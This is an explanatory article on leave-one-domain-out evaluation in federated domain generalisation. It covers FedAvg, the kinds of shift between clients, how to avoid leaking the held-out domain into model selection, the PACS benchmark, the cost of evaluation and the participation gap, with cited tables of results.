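# Leave-one-domain-out evaluation for federated domain generalisation

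## Why might a federated model fail on a client it never trained with?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many clients, such as phones, companies or hospitals, keep to themselves. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the updated model to a central server, which combines the updates. Federated domain generalisation is the narrower problem of making such a model work on a kind of data that no client held. The usual test is leave-one-domain-out evaluation, in which researchers withhold one kind of data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on what they withheld.

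*Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* (Bai, Bagchi and Inouye, 2023) describes a network of hospitals that trains a model to predict a disease from medical images. Equipment differs between hospitals, so the images do too, and the model should still work when a new hospital joins. Suppose hospitals A, B and C trained the model, and hospital D now joins with a scanner unlike any of theirs. A, B and C are participating clients, while D is an unseen client because its data was not used to train or choose the model.

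### A round of FedAvg, and what it minimises

The standard federated algorithm is FedAvg (federated averaging). *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced it with phones in mind, where the training data might be everything a person types. In each round of training, the server sends the current model to all the clients or a random fraction of them. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data for a few passes and returns the result. The server then averages the returned models parameter by parameter, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the next round starts from this average.

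Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, write the goal of this procedure as

$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i F_i(w, D_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i = 1.$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, $M$ for the number of participating clients, $D_i$ for client $i$'s data, and $F_i$ for the model's average loss (a measure of its error) on those data. The weight $\alpha_i$ is normally the client's share of all the data, $N_i / \sum_j N_j$, where $N_i$ is its number of examples, although some researchers weight every client equally, at $1/M$. If A holds 6,000 scans, B 3,000 and C 1,000, the weights by data size are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

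With those weights, the sum is the average loss over all 10,000 scans. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), would minimise the same quantity if the scans were in one place. McMahan and colleagues show that if every client takes a single gradient step on all its data before the server averages, the result equals one gradient step on the pooled data. But FedAvg lets clients take many steps between averages, because communication is slow compared with computation on the device.

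Those extra steps carry a risk, since averaging two good neural networks can produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues showed this with two small networks, each trained on a separate sample of 600 handwritten digits. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg gives clients a shared starting point every round. However, both samples came from the same collection of digits, which is an easier case than three hospitals with three scanners.

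The training objective does not include hospital D. Two models with equal losses at A, B and C therefore count as equally good, even if one reads D's scans well and the other hardly better than chance. This gap comes from minimising error on a fixed list of data holders, not from federation, so a model trained on pooled data would have it too. McMahan and colleagues assumed a fixed set of clients, each with a fixed dataset. Their concern about unrepresentative data was that one client's loss might be a poor guide to the loss over the whole federation, and the problem they studied did not include clients outside it.

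### Three kinds of difference between clients

*Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a domain as a joint probability distribution $P(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. For a hospital, $x$ is a scan and $y$ a diagnosis. Less formally, a domain is a body of data with a common origin or style, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's scans. Domain shift is a difference between domains in what the inputs look like for the same label, and it can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. The paper describes an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier that recognised people scored 99.6% on Caltech101, the image collection it was trained on, and 11.8% on another collection, LabelMe.

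Huang and colleagues separate the ways clients can differ by splitting the distribution of client $i$ into two factors, $P_i(x,y) = P_i(x \mid y)\,P_i(y)$. Here $P_i(y)$ describes how common each diagnosis is at the hospital, and $P_i(x \mid y)$ describes what the scans look like given the diagnosis.

Label skew is a difference in the first factor only. For two participating clients $i$ and $j$,

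$$P_i(y) \neq P_j(y), \qquad P_i(x \mid y) = P_j(x \mid y).$$

Huang and colleagues give the example of hospitals that specialise in different diseases. One hospital might see tumours every day and another only rarely, but a tumour looks the same on both hospitals' scans.

Domain skew reverses the pattern:

$$P_i(x \mid y) \neq P_j(x \mid y), \qquad P_i(y) = P_j(y).$$

Under domain skew, A and B see the same mix of diseases, but their scanners render the same tumour with different contrast or noise. Label skew and domain skew both make training harder, because each client's local steps pull the model towards its own data, and the averaged model may converge slowly or settle on a poor compromise. In both cases, though, the clients' losses are in the objective, so if the model performs badly on B's scans, $F_B$ rises and training has an error to reduce.

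Out-client shift is the difference between a participating client $i$ and a client $o$ outside the federation:

$$P_i(x \mid y) \neq P_o(x \mid y), \qquad P_i(y) = P_o(y).$$

The algebra is the same as for domain skew, but the sum no longer includes a term $F_o$ for the second client, so errors on D's scans do not affect the objective. The condition $P_i(y) = P_o(y)$ is a simplification that suits experiments. A real new client could easily differ in its mix of diseases as well as in its scanner.

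Bai and colleagues argue that domain skew (differences among clients) is independent of out-client shift (differences between training and test data), so an algorithm that copes with varied clients may still fail on a new one. Suppose A, B and C each own the same three scanners and use them in the same proportions. There is no domain skew among them, but D's fourth scanner is still unfamiliar to the model. If A, B and C instead each own a different scanner, and D buys the same type as A, domain skew is strong but there is no out-client shift from D's scanner.

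### What has to carry over

The model may still work at hospital D if it has captured something that is stable across hospitals. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) give the example of blood cells in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*. Measurements vary from patient to patient for biological and technical reasons, but the type of a cell depends on its chemistry in much the same way in everybody, so $P(y \mid x)$ is roughly constant while $P(x)$ changes. They also warn that a learning algorithm usually finds only an approximation to that stable relationship, and an approximation that is good for the inputs in the training data can be poor for inputs that were rare or absent there. The model can therefore fail at D even if the link between scan and diagnosis is the same everywhere.

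A theoretical bound makes the dependence on D explicit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Domain Generalization*, reproduce it in their survey of the field. For a model $h$ and $M$ source domains (the domains that the participating clients hold),

$$E_{\text{new}}(h) \le \lambda + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma + \rho) + \sum_{k=1}^{M} b_k E_k(h).$$

The left side is the model's expected error on the new domain. The sum on the right is its weighted error on the source domains, with the weights $b_k$ chosen to blend their inputs into the closest possible match for the new domain's inputs. The term $\gamma$ is the distance between that closest blend and the new domain, $\rho$ is the greatest distance between any two blends of the source domains, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single model could achieve on the new domain and its closest blend.

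Ordinary training tries to reduce the sum but does not change $\gamma$, which for raw scans depends on how D's scanner compares with the other three. Recruiting another hospital with an unusual scanner can bring the closest blend nearer to D and so reduce $\gamma$, but it can also increase $\rho$, so adding variety does not necessarily lower the bound. Because this is only an upper bound, a large $\gamma$ means that the model could fail on D but does not predict that it will.

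Federation adds its own difficulties. During local training, each client's model drifts towards that client's data, and Li and colleagues note that this can make the combined model less able to handle a new domain. Privacy rules also prevent anyone from comparing A's scans with B's to find shared features, a comparison that many methods for centralised data rely on.

### Generalisation, adaptation and personalisation

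What hospital D can offer before it uses the model decides which problem the researchers are solving. In domain generalisation, D offers nothing. The model has to work on arrival, using only what A, B and C taught it. Bai and colleagues write the aim as minimising average loss over the test domains,

$$\min_w \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(w),$$

or, for a more cautious user, minimising the loss on the worst of them. Here $w$ again stands for the model's parameters, $T$ for the number of test domains and $L_t$ for the expected loss on test domain $t$. Put this beside the FedAvg objective and the two look much alike, except that one sum runs over clients in the federation and the other over domains that nobody can see during training. Every method for domain generalisation has to find some substitute for the second sum.

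Domain adaptation is easier because the algorithm can use scans from D, typically without diagnoses, to fit the model to D. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) explain that adaptation aims for the best performance on one particular domain, while generalisation aims for a single predictor that works on any future domain. They also note that most adaptation methods have to repeat training for each new target. Muandet and colleagues had already called this the main drawback of adaptation, especially in medical diagnosis, where time is short.

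With personalisation, each client adapts the shared model to its own data and keeps its own version. This may well be sensible for a new hospital that has enough scans with diagnoses, but often it won't have them. *Federated Domain Generalization for Image Recognition via Cross Client Style Transfer* (2023) argues for a model that new hospitals can use directly, since they may have too few annotated images to train a good one. Only the model's accuracy at a new hospital before adaptation measures domain generalisation.

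In test-time training, the model updates itself on a single unlabelled test image, or a small batch of them, just before it makes a prediction. Zhou and colleagues place it between adaptation and generalisation. They expect it to score higher than pure generalisation because it uses test data, but it requires enough computing power wherever the model runs.

### From blood samples to federations

The problem is older than federated learning. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), Blanchard, Lee and Scott set out to automate the slow clinical laboratory task of identifying lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from measurements of a patient's blood sample. Using expert-labelled samples from 35 people, they trained on ten people and tested on the other 25.

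The three researchers' results already show the gap that concerns hospital D. A classifier trained on the pooled cells of the ten patients misclassified 1.41% of fresh cells from those patients and 2.32% of cells from the 25 new ones. Their proposed method had error rates of 1.32% and 2.29%. It beat pooling on new patients by only 0.03 percentage points, while the difference between familiar and new patients was about 0.9 points. Their method also had an advantage that hospital D's model usually lacks, because it used the new patient's whole unlabelled sample to make predictions, though it needed no retraining.

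Muandet and colleagues introduced the term "domain generalisation" two years later. Their algorithm searches for a transformation of the data that makes the training domains more alike while preserving the relationship between inputs and labels. The calculation compares examples from every pair of domains, so it requires all the data in one place, which a federation cannot provide.

The first federated domain generalisation methods appeared around 2021. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FedDG*, observed that models from federated training can lose accuracy at hospitals outside the federation, and defined the task of using several distributed source domains to train a model that works directly on unseen ones. Their clients exchange the amplitudes of their images' frequency components, which carry much of an image's style, and train on the resulting mixtures. In *Federated Learning with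 Domain Generalization* (2021), each client matches the features of its own data to a shared reference distribution learned during training. This aligns the domains without the server seeing anyone's data, but requires extra computation from the clients. *Multi-Source Collaborative Style Augmentation and Domain-Invariant Learning for Federated Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a third early method, Wu and Gong's COPA, which trains several classifier heads (the final layers that turn features into labels) and uses the heads from different domains together on the unseen one.

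*FedDAG* (2025), which proposes a rival method for medical images, points out that exchanging styles between clients only shares and recombines what they already have, so it does not produce data from outside the federation's overall distribution. Its method instead perturbs the training images adversarially to imitate shifts that no client has seen. For hospital D, this limit matters most if its scanner produces images unlike any blend of A's, B's and C's.

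## How is a leave-one-domain-out evaluation run?

Researchers take a dataset that contains several domains and treat one of them as the data of a new client, because they cannot measure a model's accuracy at, say, a hospital that has not joined yet. A common choice is PACS, which has 9,991 images in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The domains share the same seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person), so the task stays the same while the style changes. In one run from *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion* (2025), the participating clients hold the photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the unseen client holds the sketches.

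### The procedure

For a dataset with $K$ domains, the evaluation goes as follows.

1. Choose one domain to hold out and set all its images aside.
2. Assign the other $K-1$ domains, the source domains, to clients.
3. Train a model across those clients with FedAvg or whatever method is under study. Use only source data to choose the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the round at which to stop.
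4. Freeze the model.
5. Run the frozen model once on the held-out domain and record its accuracy.
6. Hold out a different domain and train a new model from scratch. Continue until every domain has had its turn.
7. Average the $K$ accuracies.

Training has to start from scratch in step 6 because the model from the first run has already learned from the domain that is held out next. A full evaluation on PACS therefore produces four models, each tested on a different domain. Their average score measures the training method rather than any single model that a hospital could install.

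Zhou and colleagues define the rule a little more loosely, allowing one or several source domains and treating all the rest as targets.

The simplest arrangement for step 2 is one client per source domain, as in *Hypernetwork-Driven Model Fusion for Federated Domain Generalization* (2024). Huang and colleagues do the same on PACS, with four clients when every domain takes part in training and three when they hold one out. Some researchers divide each source domain further. *FedUDG* (2026), for example, uses one, two or four clients per domain.

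Descriptions of step 6 vary. Huang and colleagues write that the evaluation means "randomly selecting one domain" as the unseen client, which sounds like a single draw, but they report a score for every held-out domain. With a single draw, the reported score for their FedAvg model could have been 60.74% (cartoons held out) or 46.16% (paintings held out).

### What the held-out data must not touch

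Because the held-out domain has to stay unseen, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends reducing any risk that information about it leaks into the model. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) excludes the target data from training, validation, hyperparameter tuning and model selection. For tuning and model selection, the researchers instead reserve 20% of each source domain as validation data.

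The rule about when to stop training is the easiest of these to break by accident. Suppose a researcher checks accuracy on the held-out sketches after each of 50 rounds and reports the best result. The researcher has then used the sketches' labels to choose the model, even though no sketch was in the training data. Huang and colleagues set the number of rounds at the point where more training brought the methods little or no further accuracy. This kind of rule keeps the held-out domain out of model selection only if researchers measure that accuracy on source data.

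Published leave-one-domain-out scores are not always comparable, because papers differ in the data they use to select models. In *Feature Diversification and Adaptation for Federated Domain Generalization*, Yang, Choi and colleagues (2024) select models on source data. They warn that their results for rival methods may therefore differ from those in the original papers, which used validation data from the test domain.

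Normalisation can leak information about the held-out domain without using any labels. Before an image enters a network, software usually subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. If these values are computed over all of PACS, they partly reflect the held-out sketches, which are mostly white paper. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) instead takes them from ImageNet, a large image collection outside the benchmark. Many networks also contain batch-normalisation layers, which store running averages of the network's internal features during training. The frozen model should keep using those averages, because recomputing them on the sketches would be a form of adaptation.

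Test data can also leak through the way a dataset is built. Rotated MNIST has six domains, each with handwritten digits turned by a different angle, and its usual version makes all six from the same 1,000 images. A model tested on upright digits has then already trained on the same images at other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data, so they use each image in only one domain.

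It can also be hard to tell whether the held-out domain is really absent from training. One evaluation in *FedUDG* combines PACS with DomainNet, whose six domains also include sketches. The smallest arrangement has three labelled clients and six unlabelled ones, which suggests that the unlabelled clients hold DomainNet's six domains. If so, the model trains on sketches even when PACS sketches are held out, and the test measures transfer to a new collection but not to a new style.

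### One domain, the mean and the worst case

Let $O_k$ be the labelled images of held-out domain $k$, and let $w_{-k}$ be the model trained without that domain. Out-client accuracy is the share of those images that the model labels correctly:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{|O_k|} \sum_{(x,y)\in O_k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x; w_{-k}) = y\right].$$

Here $\hat{y}(x; w_{-k})$ is the class to which the model gives its highest score, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Huang and colleagues define the measure in this way for a single unseen domain. Two summaries over the whole rotation are common:

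$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k, \qquad A_{\min} = \min_k A_k.$$

The choice between them can change which method looks better. On PACS, Huang and colleagues report these accuracies for FedAvg and for FedProto, in which clients also share an average feature vector for each class.

| Held-out domain | FedAvg | FedProto |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | 52.28 | 65.07 |
| Art | 46.16 | 36.56 |
| Cartoon | 60.74 | 56.98 |
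| Sketch | 51.12 | 57.87 |
| Mean | 52.57 | 54.12 |
| Worst | 46.16 | 36.56 |

FedProto scores about 1.5 points higher on the mean but 9.6 points lower on the worst domain, so a small advantage in the mean can hide a large loss on one domain. The benchmark used a fixed random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training), so these figures don't show how much either score would vary with a different seed.

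The mean suits a developer who wants the best overall accuracy across many new clients. The worst case is more useful when a failure at any one client would be serious, as it might be for a hospital. According to Zhou and colleagues, most research on domain shift uses the mean, while worst-case accuracy is common in causal inference and in work on subpopulation shift, where the proportions of different groups change between training and test. Neither number guarantees accuracy after release, because a new domain may be harder than any of those tested.

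Using the mean to predict accuracy on a new domain requires an assumption about where domains come from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state it for a closely related procedure, in which researchers average over left-out source domains to choose a model: the training and test domains are draws from a "meta-distribution", a wider distribution of domains. If $\mathcal{M}$ is that distribution, the quantity of interest is

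$$\mathbb{E}_{D \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[A(D)\right],$$

the expected accuracy on a new domain $D$ after training on $K-1$ others, and $\bar{A}$ is an estimate of it. For hospitals this might be reasonable, if the ones in the study resemble the ones that will join later. It is harder to defend for PACS. Someone chose photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches because they look different from one another, and it is not obvious what population of styles they represent. Without the assumption, $\bar{A}$ still describes how a method did on those four domains, but it is not an estimate for a fifth.

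Medical studies often need a score other than $A_k$, because the model has to outline an organ rather than name a class. Li and colleagues list the Dice coefficient for this purpose. It is twice the area of overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their areas. The rotation and averaging work the same way.

### The PACS rotation

Huang and colleagues report that the PACS domains contain 1,670 photographs, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, and these counts determine the size of all four runs.

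| Held-out domain | Source domains | Images for training | Images for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Art, Cartoon, Sketch | 8,321 | 1,670 |
| Art | Photo, Cartoon, Sketch | 7,943 | 2,048 |
| Cartoon | Photo, Art, Sketch | 7,647 | 2,344 |
| Sketch | Photo, Art, Cartoon | 6,062 | 3,929 |

Validation images have to come from those counted in the training column. If researchers set aside 20% of each source domain for validation, the sketch run has about 4,850 images left for training. The test set can also be smaller than the test column shows. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz run their final test on 80% of the held-out domain, or about 3,140 sketches. They reserve the rest for oracle selection, a separate comparison in which researchers use images from the held-out domain to help choose the model.

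The four runs differ in training set size and the balance between clients, as well as in the test domain. The model has 27% fewer training images when sketches are held out than when photographs are. Under FedAvg's usual weighting by data size, the sketch client has 47% of the weight when photographs are held out. When sketches are held out, the cartoon client has the largest weight, at 39%. A low score on sketches could therefore partly reflect a smaller training set, not only the difficulty of sketches.

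Every model in the rotation trains on three domains. In *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023) argue that keeping this number fixed makes the protocol unreliable if used alone. They propose also measuring how accuracy changes as the number of training domains grows, and how it changes when researchers swap the training domains but keep their number the same.

Because the test sets differ so much in size, the final average also depends on whether it gives equal weight to domains or to images. The accuracies below are invented to show the difference.

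| Invented accuracies (%) | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Mean over domains | Mean over images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 90 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 70.0 | 65.5 |
| Method Y | 76 | 66 | 68 | 66 | 69.0 | 68.1 |

The mean over domains for method X is $(90+70+70+50)/4 = 70$. For the mean over images, each accuracy counts in proportion to the size of its test set:

$$\frac{1670(90) + 2048(70) + 2344(70) + 3929(50)}{9991} \approx 65.5.$$

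Method X leads by one point when each domain is weighted equally but trails by 2.6 points when each image is weighted equally. Sketches make up 39% of PACS images, so X's weakness on them lowers its average more under image weighting.

The usual PACS score is the mean over domains, which weights each domain equally. This fits the idea that each domain is one draw from a wider distribution, because the number of sketches in PACS is not evidence of how often a new client will hold sketches. A mean over images would give the accuracy on a new collection with the same mixture of styles as PACS, which is rarely of interest. A developer who knows which kinds of client are likely to join could reasonably weight the domains to match.

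### What it costs

Each score requires a complete federated training, with all its rounds of communication. For one method on one dataset, the number of trainings is

$$\text{domains} \times \text{seeds} \times \text{hyperparameter settings}.$$

With four domains, three seeds and 20 settings, researchers have to run 240 trainings. *Hypernetwork-Driven Model Fusion for Federated Domain Generalization* uses three seeds and 200 rounds per training. At that length, one setting on a four-domain dataset takes 2,400 rounds, and a search over 20 settings would take 48,000. Researchers have to repeat this for every method in the comparison.

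Many studies understandably limit how many models they train. The hypernetwork paper takes guidance on hyperparameters from earlier papers. Huang and colleagues list fixed hyperparameter values for each method and use a fixed seed, but their comparison still has 195 scores, from 13 rows of results over 15 held-out domains in four datasets. Using three seeds and 20 hyperparameter settings for each score would raise the number of trainings to 11,700.

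Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran a fuller search, although they trained on pooled data and not in a federation. They used their software, DomainBed, to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets. For each algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings, then repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. They changed the settings to check whether one method had beaten another only because its random search "got lucky", which repeating the training with the same settings could not show. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

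That total works out to 85 training splits for each algorithm, setting and repeat, although the seven datasets have only 31 domains combined. The extra splits presumably come from one of the study's model-selection rules, which leaves out a second domain during training.

### Other procedures with similar names

**Leave-one-client-out testing** withholds a client instead of a domain. Zhou and Konukoglu (2023), in *FedFA*, train on $M-1$ of $M$ clients and test on the remaining one. In their experiments on Office-Caltech, a set of photographs from four sources, each client holds one domain, so this is the same as leaving out a domain. The two tests differ when several clients share a domain. If four clients each held a quarter of the PACS sketches, withholding one of them would still leave about 2,950 sketches in training, so the model would be tested on a domain it had already trained on.

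Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use **leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** to choose a model before the final test. If sketches are the held-out domain, three domains remain: photographs, paintings and cartoons. For each hyperparameter setting, the researchers train on two of these and check accuracy on the third, repeating this until each has been the third domain once. They pick the setting with the best average accuracy, retrain on all three domains and only then test on the sketches. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) uses the term in the same sense.

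A study can choose its model with a validation set from the source domains and still hold out another domain for the final test. Li and colleagues, however, call this final test leave-one-domain-out validation and list it with two rules for choosing models, as if the three were alternatives. When a paper uses the term, it helps to check whether the left-out domain produced the reported score or helped to choose the model.

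**Removing a client to measure its contribution** serves to divide credit or payment fairly within a federation. Huang and colleagues call their version a leave-one-out experiment. They subtract client $i$'s model $w_i$ from the finished average $w$ and rescale what is left:

$$w^{-i} = \frac{w - \alpha_i w_i}{1 - \alpha_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is again the client's weight. They then measure how far accuracy falls. With hospitals A, B and C at weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing A leaves a model that is 75% B's and 25% C's. But B and C began their last round of training from an average that already included A's earlier work, so A's scans have still influenced the result. The subtraction does not turn A into an unseen client.

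Huang and colleagues also describe the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is a weighted average of how much accuracy changes when a client is added to each possible group of the other clients. Here the model without A is actually trained without A's data. But the Shapley value still measures how much A adds to accuracy on a standard test set, which may contain nothing from an unfamiliar domain. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of groups doubles with each new client. Three hospitals form eight possible groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024.

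## How does the score differ from accuracy on the clients that took part?

Before training starts, hospitals A, B and C could each set aside some scans and later test the finished model on them. This gives in-distribution accuracy, because the test scans come from the same scanners and the same kinds of patient as the training scans. It estimates how well the model will read new scans at these three hospitals if nothing there changes, but not how well it will read scans at hospital D.

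Huang and colleagues call this measure cross-client accuracy. Let $w$ be a model trained on clients from all $K$ domains, and let $C_k$ be the share of fresh test images from domain $k$ that it labels correctly. Cross-client accuracy is the mean over domains:

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k.$$

Its counterpart for unseen clients is $\bar{A}$, the mean out-client accuracy.

A model that had only memorised its training images would have a low $C_k$, because the test images are new. A high $C_k$ therefore shows that the model has learned something general about domain $k$, but what it learned could be specific to that domain. For instance, a classifier might recognise sketched guitars by a few typical pencil strokes, and so score well on new sketches but fail on photographs.

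### New clients from the same population

A new hospital doesn't always bring a new kind of data. If D has the same type of scanner as A and treats similar patients, its scans will differ from A's only as much as any two hospitals' scans do. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) measures how much accuracy a model loses on new clients like this.

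They treat clients as random draws from a population $\mathcal{P}$, such as all the phones that could run a keyboard app. If every client counts equally, the expected loss on fresh data from the $M$ participating clients, and the expected loss over the whole population, are

$$F_{\text{part}}(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{D}_c}[f(w;\xi)], \qquad F_{\text{unseen}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{P}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{D}_c}[f(w;\xi)].$$

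Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the distribution of client $c$'s data, $\xi$ is one labelled example and $f$ is the model's loss on that example. The participation gap is $F_{\text{unseen}} - F_{\text{part}}$. The out-of-sample gap, the usual measure of overfitting, is $F_{\text{part}}$ minus the loss on the training data. If all clients had the same distribution, the participation gap would be zero, because every expectation in both formulas would be equal.

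Yuan and colleagues use a three-way split to measure both gaps. They withhold some clients, then some of the data at each remaining client, perhaps 20% each time. With 1,000 clients holding 100 examples each, 800 clients would train on 64,000 examples and keep 16,000 for validation. The other 200 clients would provide 20,000 test examples. Withholding only clients would mix the two gaps together, because the test examples and the clients would both be new. There would be no new clients to test if only examples were withheld.

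They applied the split to six tasks. Four involve classifying images: handwritten digits (EMNIST-10), handwritten digits and letters (EMNIST-62), and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The other two involve predicting the next character in Shakespeare and the next word on Stack Overflow. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points for federated training, except in the last column, which gives the participation gap for training on pooled data.

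| Task | Training data | Fresh data, same clients | Unseen clients | Participation gap | Gap, pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-10 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| EMNIST-62 | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Shakespeare | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Stack Overflow | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

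The federated models were 0.3 to 3.0 points less accurate on new clients than on fresh data from the clients that took part. On every task except EMNIST-10, accuracy fell more between the training data and fresh data from the same clients. The drop on new clients is about as large with pooled training, so it comes from having data from a limited number of clients and not from averaging models.

These averages can hide low accuracy at individual clients. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy at unseen clients tends to have a longer tail at the low end, so an average gap of 0.9 points on EMNIST-62 could include much larger drops in accuracy for a few writers. They recommend reporting the spread across clients as well as the mean.

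The size of the gap also depends on how researchers create the clients. In EMNIST, each writer's characters form a natural client, but CIFAR is a single collection that researchers have to divide. They often give each client a different mixture of labels and then draw images at random within each label. When Yuan and colleagues divided EMNIST this way, each client's images of a given character resembled the other clients' images of it, and the participation gap almost disappeared, even though the clients differed more in their labels than real writers do.

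The researchers therefore grouped similar-looking CIFAR images. A pretrained network turned each image into a feature vector, a clustering algorithm grouped the vectors within each label, and a matching step combined similar groups from different labels into clients. This brought the gap back, but the CIFAR gaps in the table partly reflect the researchers' choice of clustering.

The gap narrows as more clients take part in training. In an experiment on EMNIST digits, Yuan and colleagues kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied how many writers it came from, from 5% of the writers with 128 examples each to 80% with eight each. Accuracy was higher with more writers, for both participating and unseen clients.

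That remedy works because it makes the participants a better sample of the population that new clients come from, but it does not help with a new domain. A federation could recruit a hundred more hospitals with the same three scanners as A, B and C, and its training data would be no closer to the images from a fourth scanner. Yuan and colleagues draw the same distinction. In their setting, the training and deployment distributions converge as clients join, whereas in the typical out-of-distribution problem they never do.

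In the simplest PACS arrangement, with one client per domain, researchers can't measure the participation gap separately, because withholding the sketch client withholds every sketch. They could instead divide each source domain among several clients and withhold one client per source domain, along with the whole held-out domain. But if they divided the sketches at random, all the sketch clients would share one distribution and the gap would be zero, so they would need natural clients, such as individual artists.

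### The same domain with and without its client

Huang and colleagues ran FedAvg with all four domains of a dataset taking part, then ran it again with each domain held out in turn. The table shows both accuracies for each domain. The Digits dataset combines four collections of digit images (MNIST, USPS, SVHN and SYN), and Office-Caltech combines four collections of object photographs.

| Dataset | Domain | Participating | Held out | Change |
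|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | MNIST | 90.40 | 32.60 | −57.80 |
| | USPS | 60.30 | 47.20 | −13.10 |
| | SVHN | 34.68 | 13.91 | −20.77 |
| | SYN | 46.99 | 13.54 | −33.45 |
| | **Mean** | **58.09** | **26.81** | **−31.28** |
| Office-Caltech | Amazon | 81.99 | 67.47 | −14.52 |
| | Caltech | 73.21 | 58.12 | −15.09 |
| | DSLR | 79.37 | 80.00 | +0.63 |
| | Webcam | 67.93 | 43.10 | −24.83 |
| | **Mean** | **75.62** | **62.17** | **−13.45** |
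| PACS | Photo | 76.09 | 52.28 | −23.81 |
| | Art | 64.19 | 46.16 | −18.03 |
| | Cartoon | 83.50 | 60.74 | −22.76 |
| | Sketch | 89.40 | 51.12 | −38.28 |
| | **Mean** | **78.30** | **52.57** | **−25.73** |

These figures come from the 2023 preprint by Huang and colleagues, who published the journal version in December 2024. *ATR-Bench* (Ashraf, Peerzada and colleagues, 2025) cites the journal version and gives the same figures, to the second decimal, for both participating and held-out domains. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce every decimal, so the *ATR-Bench* figures are reprinted and do not independently confirm the results.

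The mean falls on all three datasets, and the drops are much larger than the participation gaps of up to 3 points that Yuan and colleagues found. The tasks and models differ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable, but a new domain is clearly a much bigger change here than a new writer.

On Digits, MNIST loses the most points, partly because its accuracy was highest to begin with. Guessing among ten equally common digits gives 10% accuracy. As a share of its accuracy above that level, MNIST loses 72%, compared with 84% for SVHN, 90% for SYN and only 26% for USPS. The held-out scores for SVHN and SYN are both below 14%, hardly better than guessing.

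The participating clients' scores on Digits are also low for such a simple task, and an unseen client can score higher. SCAFFOLD, which corrects the drift of each client's local training, scored 82.39% on USPS with USPS held out, while FedAvg scored only 60.30% when it had USPS images to train on. FedAvg's weakness on unseen digits may therefore come partly from generally poor training.

DSLR is the exception on Office-Caltech. Its accuracy rose by 0.63 points when it was held out, possibly because the similar Webcam pictures stayed in training. A rise that small in a single run isn't evidence that leaving DSLR out helps. The effect of leaving a domain out evidently depends on the training method as well as the images. FedProx, which penalises clients for moving far from the server's model, also scored slightly higher on DSLR when it was held out (85.33% against 84.67%), but FedProto fell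 from 90.00% to 76.00% and SCAFFOLD from 78.02% to 59.33%.

On PACS, FedAvg is less accurate on every domain when that domain is held out than when its clients take part in training. Sketches fall the most, from the best of the four domains to the third best, while art is the worst in both cases. A developer who saw only the accuracy on participating clients would have picked sketches as the safest domain.

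### What else changes when a domain leaves training

The two columns in the table come from different models, and leaving out a domain changes more than the kinds of image in training. Each difference between the columns therefore can't be attributed solely to the model never having seen a domain.

Holding out sketches on PACS cuts the amount of training data by 39% and the number of clients from four to three. Huang and colleagues kept training at 50 rounds, with ten passes over the local data per round, so a run with fewer images also has fewer training steps in total.

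But having only three clients could also help the held-out score, since the server has fewer conflicting models to average, which could make training easier. The net effect might be to raise or lower the score, and it probably varies by domain, since removing a large client changes the data and the average more than removing a small one.

Chance could also affect the comparison, because every score comes from a single seed. This matters little for the 58-point fall on MNIST but a great deal for DSLR.

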